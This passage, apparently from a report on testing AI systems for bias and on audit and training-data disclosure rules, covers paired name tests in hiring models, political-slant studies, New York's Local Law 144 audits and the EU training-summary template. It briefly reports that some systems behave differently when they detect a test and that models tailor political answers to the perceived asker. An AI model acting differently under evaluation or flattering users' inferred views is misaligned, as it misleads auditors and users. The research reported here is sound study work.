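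She would need about 350 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap like the one in this example. If the gap were one percentage point and the two versions got different results in 6% of pairs, she would need about 4,700.

The impact ratio also depends heavily on how selective the system is. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* summarises Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often. That is an impact ratio of about 0.67, but because callbacks were rare, the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested in the paper, had a similar gap of 3.01 points, but in favour of Black-sounding names. It called back about 42% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.93, well above the threshold. Chance still cannot plausibly explain that gap, because 2,183 pairs favoured the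 Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one, which gives a z of about 12.

The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts acceptances or rejections. The tool in the invented example rejects 70% of A versions and 76% of B versions. Dividing those rates gives 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the acceptance rates.

*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, showed that the rule can cause large errors, both by flagging procedures that treat groups equally and by passing ones that don't. In a small sample, a single selection can change the result. If an employer selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. American courts use both the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, which often give opposite answers. A report should therefore include the four counts in the table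 above so that readers can calculate the ratio, the gap and the significance. The four-fifths rule concerns the selection of real applicants, so for invented ones its threshold is only a rough benchmark for the size of a disparity.

### What recent hiring tests found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the paper cited earlier for finding that the racial gap had reversed in newer models, shows what a large paired test involves. Gao, Jiang and Yan took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and their names came from lists used in earlier field experiments. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time, at temperature zero. The four pairs for an advert are not independent, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals by resampling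 whole adverts.

The study also tested thirteen models for gender bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two showed no detectable gap. Gaps may also shrink. In OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white-sounding names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names in 2024, and in a model from March 2026 it was too small to detect. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the study, so the study's evidence for the older pattern in language models comes from one system.

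Vohra and Ravikiran found even less in five models that were current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. Each area had twelve base applications, submitted under forty pairs of first names and surnames signalling race and gender. The models scored applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

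The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. That gap is in the same direction as those in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but was too small to be statistically significant after the correction. The studies also used different applications and mostly different models. Together they suggest that name-based gaps in current models are usually small when the prompt is simple and the applications are short. They are weaker evidence about commercial hiring tools, because bias reappeared in the earlier interpretability study when realistic context was added.

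### Testing for political slant

To test for political slant, the tester compares viewpoints instead of groups. One method is to ask the model for help with opposite sides of the same issue and compare the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. A model from Anthropic graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

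Anthropic used one of its own products to grade its models and its competitors', so the choice of grader matters. It also tried GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on what counts as even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

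Another method is to give the model a political questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three well-known sets of questions and collected 30,990 responses. One set came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Under the default prompt, all six models leaned left on all three sets. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time.

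The researchers then added one sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican, and the share of answers closer to Democrats fell to 14–43%. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. The paper's headline figure, based on a measure of distance between sets of answers, is that models moved eight times as far to the right as to the left. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of answers, which shifted 28–62 points to the right and 10–17 points to the left. Models that already gave mostly left-leaning answers had less room to move left.

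Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and that by default they answer as if that person wants a left-leaning answer. When the models were asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, 75% of the time they picked the one Democrats prefer, even with no identity given. Some of the shift could instead come from models treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and the researchers accept that this is probably part of it. Under either explanation, a score from a single prompt is a poor guide to what conservative users will see. Testers should vary the user's stated identity and report the full range of results.

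She should also check whether the questions are balanced between left and right. Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. A model that tends to agree with every statement would therefore score as right-wing even if it had no consistent politics.

### How a test can mislead

Besides race and gender, first names suggest a person's age, because they go in and out of fashion, and many also suggest social class. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how models read the names in their test and found that impressions of social class closely followed race. A tester may be measuring the effect of class if names within one group get very different results, or if the gap between groups shrinks when she compares names with similar class associations. Stating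 the same graduation year on both CVs helps to keep the apparent age constant.

Choosing names that suggest a higher social class does not fully solve the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research showing that people associate names common among the children of highly educated mothers less strongly with a race, so adjusting for class can weaken the signal the tester wants. Published ratings are of limited help because, as *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) notes, the main study of perceived race and the main study of perceived class are separate papers, and both give their results for individual names only in charts.

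A tester can ask the model what it infers from each name or CV. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) did this with CVs that listed affiliations and languages as well as names. Four models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for white versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The study's comparison was therefore closer to "marked as a minority" against "unmarked" than to one race against another.

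A system that shows no bias in a test of names may still be racially biased, because text can also signal race in other ways, such as dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated text in African American Vernacular English as less professional in tone. The paper suggests that developers may have overcorrected for names in hiring judgments without removing the disadvantages based on dialect.

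Wording can change the result or even its direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job adverts for six models. Adverts in stereotypically masculine language, which emphasised assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that emphasised cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that rephrasing their instructions made no detectable difference once they had corrected their mistake with the names. A tester cannot know in advance whether wording will matter, so she should try several versions of the prompt and check whether the gap always favours the same group.

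In political tests, wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write about 74,000 passages on fourteen topics in sixteen languages. For each model, topic and language, they collected passages for each side and neutral ones, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. About 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. Of the rest, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. Each language used only one set of translated phrases, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translations. An English-only test with one prompt per topic would still miss most of the variation.

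A test of the bare model may not show how the finished product behaves. The warning sign is that the same inputs produce different gaps through the programming interface and through the product. The two may also run different models. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that ChatGPT's app was safer than the programming interface, but because the app ran a different model, the audit could not establish whether the model or the app's added protections explained the improvement. Developers' own tests can also leave out parts of the product. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, excludes answers that use web search, so its results do not cover bias in the choice of sources.

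Providers can also change a model after the test. Facchini ran the startup test in September 2025 and again a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service he used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated identifier. Its pattern of biases had changed even though the prompt was identical (p = 0.005 for the nine effects together). The advantage for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared.

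The test collected thousands of answers but used only six French names, so the evidence for each individual change is weaker than the number of answers suggests. When Facchini treated the names instead of the answers as the unit of analysis, no single change remained significant after correction. He also had no record of which version OpenAI had served in 2025, so he could not say whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how the model ran. To catch such changes, a deployer can rerun a fixed set of pairs regularly and whenever the logged version changes. Under New York City's audit law, a result can be used for up to a year, which may be longer than the tested model stays in use.

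Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If fourteen unbiased models are each tested once at the 5% level, there is about an even chance that at least one will appear biased. With 36 independent comparisons, the chance is about 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for fourteen models is 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the racial gaps for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) are significant at the usual 5% level but not at this stricter one. Readers have reason to be suspicious of a report that highlights one striking gap without giving the number of comparisons made.

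A related mistake can arise when a test compares several groups. Morla and colleagues scored applications under names from six groups and took the difference between the highest and lowest average. In an earlier draft, they compared this spread with the typical difference between two runs of the same application, found it was about 2.4 times as large, and concluded that there was substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the difference between two. For normally distributed noise, the expected ranges are about 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, so a ratio of about 2.25 would appear with no bias. The fair comparison is with the spread across six runs of an identical application.

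Some systems behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result on an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

If a tester changes only the names and avoids these mistakes, she can conclude that the names caused the difference in results. She still won't know why they had that effect. The model may have learned an association from its training text, or post-training may have introduced or reversed one. The deployer's prompt may favour something the model associates with one group, or a filter may treat some names as errors. Any of these could produce the same 300 and 240 shortlisted CVs.

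When a test changes several details at once, it is uncertain which of them caused a difference in the output. Keita and colleagues gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs in male and female versions with matching work histories. The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions in every setting, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 of the CVs, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The descriptions affected the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Without the follow-up, a reader could easily have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's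 stated gender.

Finding the responsible component of a product is harder, because components interact. Neumann and Singh compare an AI system to a blended soup, where it is hard to pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong and the combination itself may be the problem. A prompt to prefer unbroken employment might do no harm with one model but produce a gender gap with another that associates women's careers with breaks.

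The vendor of the accounting tool could look for the cause by rerunning the same pairs, changing one component each time. If the gap disappears when the vendor deletes a line from the system prompt, deleting that line may be enough to fix the tool. But the model may still contain the association that the line triggered, and another customer's prompt could trigger it again.

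## What bias audits have changed

An audit that finds a gap helps people only if someone then fixes the tool or stops using it. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from two cases. In 2018, researchers publicly exposed errors in commercial face-analysis software, and the companies were free to ignore the findings. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission audits of certain hiring tools and publish the results.

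### Public exposure of face-analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. The services had overall error rates of 6–12%, but misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

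The three companies received the results, without company names, in December 2017. The researchers published the results in February 2018 and named all three. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies not named in the first study (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 error | Darker-skinned women, 2018 error | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 error | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 error |
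|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. The audit therefore probably did at least speed up the corrections. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies did not have to reduce it to narrow the gap.

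Kairos and Amazon are a poor control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, and Amazon because police were using its software. The comparison shows that large errors persisted elsewhere in the industry, but it can't measure the effect of being named. Amazon's later results are more informative. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released an update after the follow-up named it, and that its disparities between groups were then smallest on gender classification, the task on which it had been publicly audited.

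*Saving Face* concludes from the same pattern that companies may fix only the tasks that outsiders have tested. The companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark, since the 2018 paper contained enough information to reconstruct it. A company's own figures can also overstate its progress. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

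In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. Those decisions followed mass protests for racial equality, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, replaces voluntary correction with a duty to audit. It applies to employers and employment agencies and works as follows:

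1. The employer works out whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions, including human ones.
2. The employer hires an independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the employer or in the result. The employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
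3. The auditor obtains data on how the tool treated real applicants. The data can come from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical.
4. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the rate is the share of a group scoring above the median. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.
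5. The employer publishes a summary on the jobs section of its website and notifies applicants that it uses the tool. It does not have to offer them another form of assessment unless some other law requires one.
6. The employer repeats the audit every year.

This law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

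The median rule can hide a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the accounting job, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

### Why silence means nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so rates may differ in other parts of the job market.

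The study can't show whether the 95% of employers with no audit online broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have decided not to publish an unfavourable audit, or may have posted one where nobody could find it. Employers may also have decided that their tool isn't covered, which they can easily arrange. If two employers buy the same software and one gives its score slightly less weight than the interview, only the other has to publish an audit, and outsiders can't see those weights.

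The students' findings are consistent with full compliance if the law covered only the 18 employers that published audits, and with 9% compliance if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many do not. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

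Employers also have a reason to withhold audits, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a federal discrimination claim, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers do sometimes publish unflattering results. Each audit contains many ratios, some based on few applicants, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

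Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. If *s* of the *n* known members of a group were selected, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women, the women's rate would be between 45/125 (if none of the 25 were selected) and 70/125 (if all were), and the ratio would be between 0.72 and 1.12.

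By this method, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate a range could be below 0.8. The researchers got that figure by assuming the worst case for each group separately, and those cases can't all be true at once. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. About one in six reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other employers' reports contained identical results, probably because they shared pooled data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of that data came from each employer.

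Pooling results across jobs can also conceal bias in individual ones. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants for accounting, and the reverse for warehouse work. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 in each job, but 1 when the jobs are pooled. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

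### Enforcement up to late 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce the law. This was unlikely to work well, since applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much the score counted. As of June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The violations were only "potential" because even state auditors could not determine from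 public information whether the law applied.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the busiest auditors under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department also has more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

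WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A subpoena could reveal how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders can't see. But the firm is mainly discussing consumer protection cases, and Wright and colleagues found no power in Local Law 144 itself to investigate proactively. Whether the department can make employers hand over records may matter more than its larger budget.

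### Do audits give false assurance?

Supporters of audits argue that they create a public record and give companies a reason to fix faults. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits outside scrutiny with making systems fairer, citing *Gender Shades* and Twitter's decision to stop using an image-cropping algorithm that favoured white faces. Local Law 144 has created such a record, since few of the 116 audits would otherwise be public. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased and nobody has to audit their decisions.

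Critics reply that a narrow audit can appear to certify a system the auditor barely examined. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. They also cite a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the law requires no test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law leaves auditors to decide how they access the tool, what evidence they collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to help employers comply, but even their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), discusses problems with the law's metrics and the reliability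 of the data.

The critics are right that these audits are unreliable as certificates of fairness, but the audits are still worth having as a record, provided that readers treat a good ratio as weak evidence. Nobody has shown that the law has reduced discrimination, and too much is missing from the record for anyone to show it.

### Which design choices the evidence supports

The strongest case is for changing the scope. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a covered tool. With both changes, an inspector could identify a missing audit as a violation by finding out what software the employer runs. Broad definitions do have drawbacks. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole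 Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the definitions in New York's pending AI bills could cover routine software. A rule limited to tools that score or rank applicants would largely avoid this problem.

Good evidence also supports a central public archive with a fixed format. Some employers posted each new audit at the address of the old one, which erased the earlier results, and Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Audits could also improve by following *Gender Shades*, which ran the same repeatable test on competing products and named them, so anyone could see which company had fallen behind. Employers choosing a hiring tool can't make that comparison from audits that use different data.

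There is less evidence on who should choose the auditor. An auditor who depends on employers for work has a reason to please them, and Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found companies and their outside auditors reported false data. But no study has compared auditors chosen by employers with auditors assigned by a regulator under this law. Better access to data seems at least as important, because the vendor usually holds the data an auditor needs and the law places no duties on vendors.

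Higher fines would achieve little while the department rarely detects violations. Some employers could also still find it cheaper to pay them than to publish a bad audit and risk a federal lawsuit. Wright and colleagues discuss two remedies: a minimum acceptable ratio, and a safe harbour that would protect employers who publish their audits. A minimum would give employers a direct reason to fix a tool, but it would be unfair to some whose samples are small. A safe harbour would probably lead more employers to publish, but if it were too generous, it would remove the threat of litigation that gives them a reason to correct bad results.

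## Writing a training-data summary

Outsiders can test a system for bias without the developer's help, but finding out what it was trained on is harder because only the developer has the records. They therefore depend on the training-data summary, a public document that describes the sources and kinds of data without releasing the data itself.

The practice began with datasets rather than models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and six colleagues, proposed that datasets come with a document like the sheet that lists an electronic component's operating limits. Whoever creates a dataset would explain why and how they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. They would also say whether it identifies groups, such as ages or genders, and how those groups are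 distributed. A team that assembled 10,000 photographs for one purpose can provide all of this, but a developer that trains on trillions of tokens from millions of websites can't do so for every source. Its summary has to be less detailed, and the main choice in writing it is how much detail to leave out.

### One web page at four levels of detail

Suppose a novelist has posted the first chapter of her novel on her website and wants to know whether a developer trained a model on it.

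Some summaries mention only "publicly available internet data". That describes her chapter and almost everything else online, so she can't tell whether her chapter was used. The phrase lets the developer avoid revealing anything useful to competitors or lawyers. OpenAI, Google and Mistral disclosed little more than this in 2025. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models described the training data only briefly and fell far short of what EU rules already required. All three companies have since published summaries for some of their models.

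The novelist can learn much more if the summary names a crawl and its version. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes each snapshot free, with a searchable index of addresses. If she knows which snapshot the developer used, she can look up her page. If the page is missing, the developer did not get it from that snapshot, though it may have found a copy elsewhere. If the page is there, the developer had the chapter but may have filtered it out before training, since developers discard much of a raw crawl as duplicates or junk. Naming the snapshot takes one line and reveals little that competitors couldn't guess, but it also lets any copyright lawyer do the same search.

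Naming Common Crawl without the version removes most of this value. There are more than a hundred snapshots, and finding her page in one would not show that the developer used that one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an analysis by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that most developers left out the version.

Many developers also collect pages with their own crawlers, and a summary can list the domains those pages came from (site names such as example.com). If the novelist's domain is on the list, she knows that the developer took something from her site, but not whether it took the chapter. If she publishes on a shared blogging platform, the list may show only the platform's name. A crawler normally records the address of each page it fetches, so counting the pages from each domain takes little work. Developers have more reason to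 worry about publishing the list, because competitors could see which sites they found worth collecting, and the owners of those sites could demand payment or sue. As of August 2026, AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that disclosed which websites it crawled, although the EU template requires a list.

Only an index of documents gives her a direct answer. It provides work-level disclosure, which is enough detail to tell whether the developer used a particular book, image or article. She could search for her page's address or, if the index includes the text, for a sentence from the chapter. Searching for a sentence would also find copies that others had posted without her knowledge.

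To build such an index, the developer has to track each document through every round of filtering, then host the result. If the text is searchable, the index may also expose personal information. The developer could instead publish fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each document. The novelist could then compute the code for her chapter and look it up. But an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if one character changes, so she would miss a copy with different line breaks.

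Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that developers could not comply with a California bill that would require them to identify the copyrighted works they trained on, because the information often doesn't exist and they can't realistically obtain it. This is a strong objection to requiring a list of works and their owners, since copyright arises without registration and no complete register exists. It is much weaker against requiring an index of web addresses, which a developer can publish without knowing who owns the content.

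### The EU template, section by section

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The developer has to use the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under a recital to the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The Commission concluded that listing individual works would go beyond a "summary", so the template requires nothing more detailed than a partial list of domains.

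The form covers every stage of training, including post-training. It does not cover documents that a finished product retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The employer's documents in the accounting tool's hidden context would therefore not appear on the form.

*General information.* The developer names itself and the exact model, gives the date of its release in the EU and links to the summary of any model it modified. It then ticks the types of data it used and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a factor of 10,000), and over 10 trillion. Open Future had proposed exact figures for both size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the ranges. The developer also gives the latest date of data collection and describes the languages in the data. It has to describe regional or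 demographic characteristics only if that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.

*Data sources.* The required detail varies greatly with the kind of source:

| Kind of data | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from copyright holders or their representatives | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
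| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages collected by the developer's crawlers | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the dates; the kinds of site; the domains that supplied the most content |
| User data | Whether it came from conversations with the model or from other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated it; information about any others |
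| Anything else, such as scanned books or human-written answers | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that the developer used. If a developer trains on public text datasets totaling 5 trillion tokens, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

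The developer lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. If it scraped a million domains, it lists 100,000, and the owners of the other 900,000 won't find theirs in the summary. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The novelist's site, with one chapter and a biography, would almost certainly miss either list. The Commission recommends that developers say, when asked, whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

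The template also has different rules for public datasets and crawled pages. A developer that takes the novelist's page from Common Crawl doesn't have to list any domains, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. For public datasets, the template requires the name and a link, but doesn't expressly require the version. A developer that wants its summary to be useful should link to the exact snapshots it used.

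The template requires the least detail about licensed data, because the Commission reasons that copyright holders are parties to the deals and so already know about them. A newspaper that sells its own archive would know, but the novelist may not, since the template also counts licences from collecting societies and other representatives. If one of these licensed her book without telling her, the summary would show only a tick next to "text".

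*Processing.* EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of some automated copying of their work, and the developer must describe how it respected those opt-outs. In the section on crawling, it must also state whether its crawlers obeyed paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks crawlers to stay out. An owner needs a crawler's name to block it individually, but AI Accountability Lab found that some companies, including Mistral, left the names out. The developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

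A team that has to fill in the form should start keeping records before training. The sizes in the general information refer to the data after filtering, so a team that kept only the raw totals would have to repeat the work. For each source, the team should log the name, version, address, collection dates, licence and amount of data left after filtering.

The developer has to post the summary prominently on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Several models can share one summary if its content is the same for all of them. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as the developer of a new one describes only the data it added.

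### Dates, fines and amendments

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and may explain any gaps if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce the duty (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

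The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that to impose it, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Act caps many fines for small companies at the lower of the two figures, but not this one. Open-source developers must also publish the summary, although the Act exempts many of them from other paperwork.

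The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amending law, did not change the summary duty, the fine or the 2027 deadline. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement on 2 August, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Enforcement seems to have mattered more than the duty itself. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began. AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August. On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed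 80 summaries. Enforcement can't explain the whole increase, because developers released many new models in that time and the researchers may have become better at finding summaries. The Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, not whether it used a particular work, so its review won't settle the novelist's question.

### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public, including individuals and government agencies. It has no exemption for small companies. The law covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022 that are available to Californians. Developers had to post their first documentation by 1 January 2026. They must also post documentation before releasing a new system or a substantial update, which includes retraining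 or fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance.

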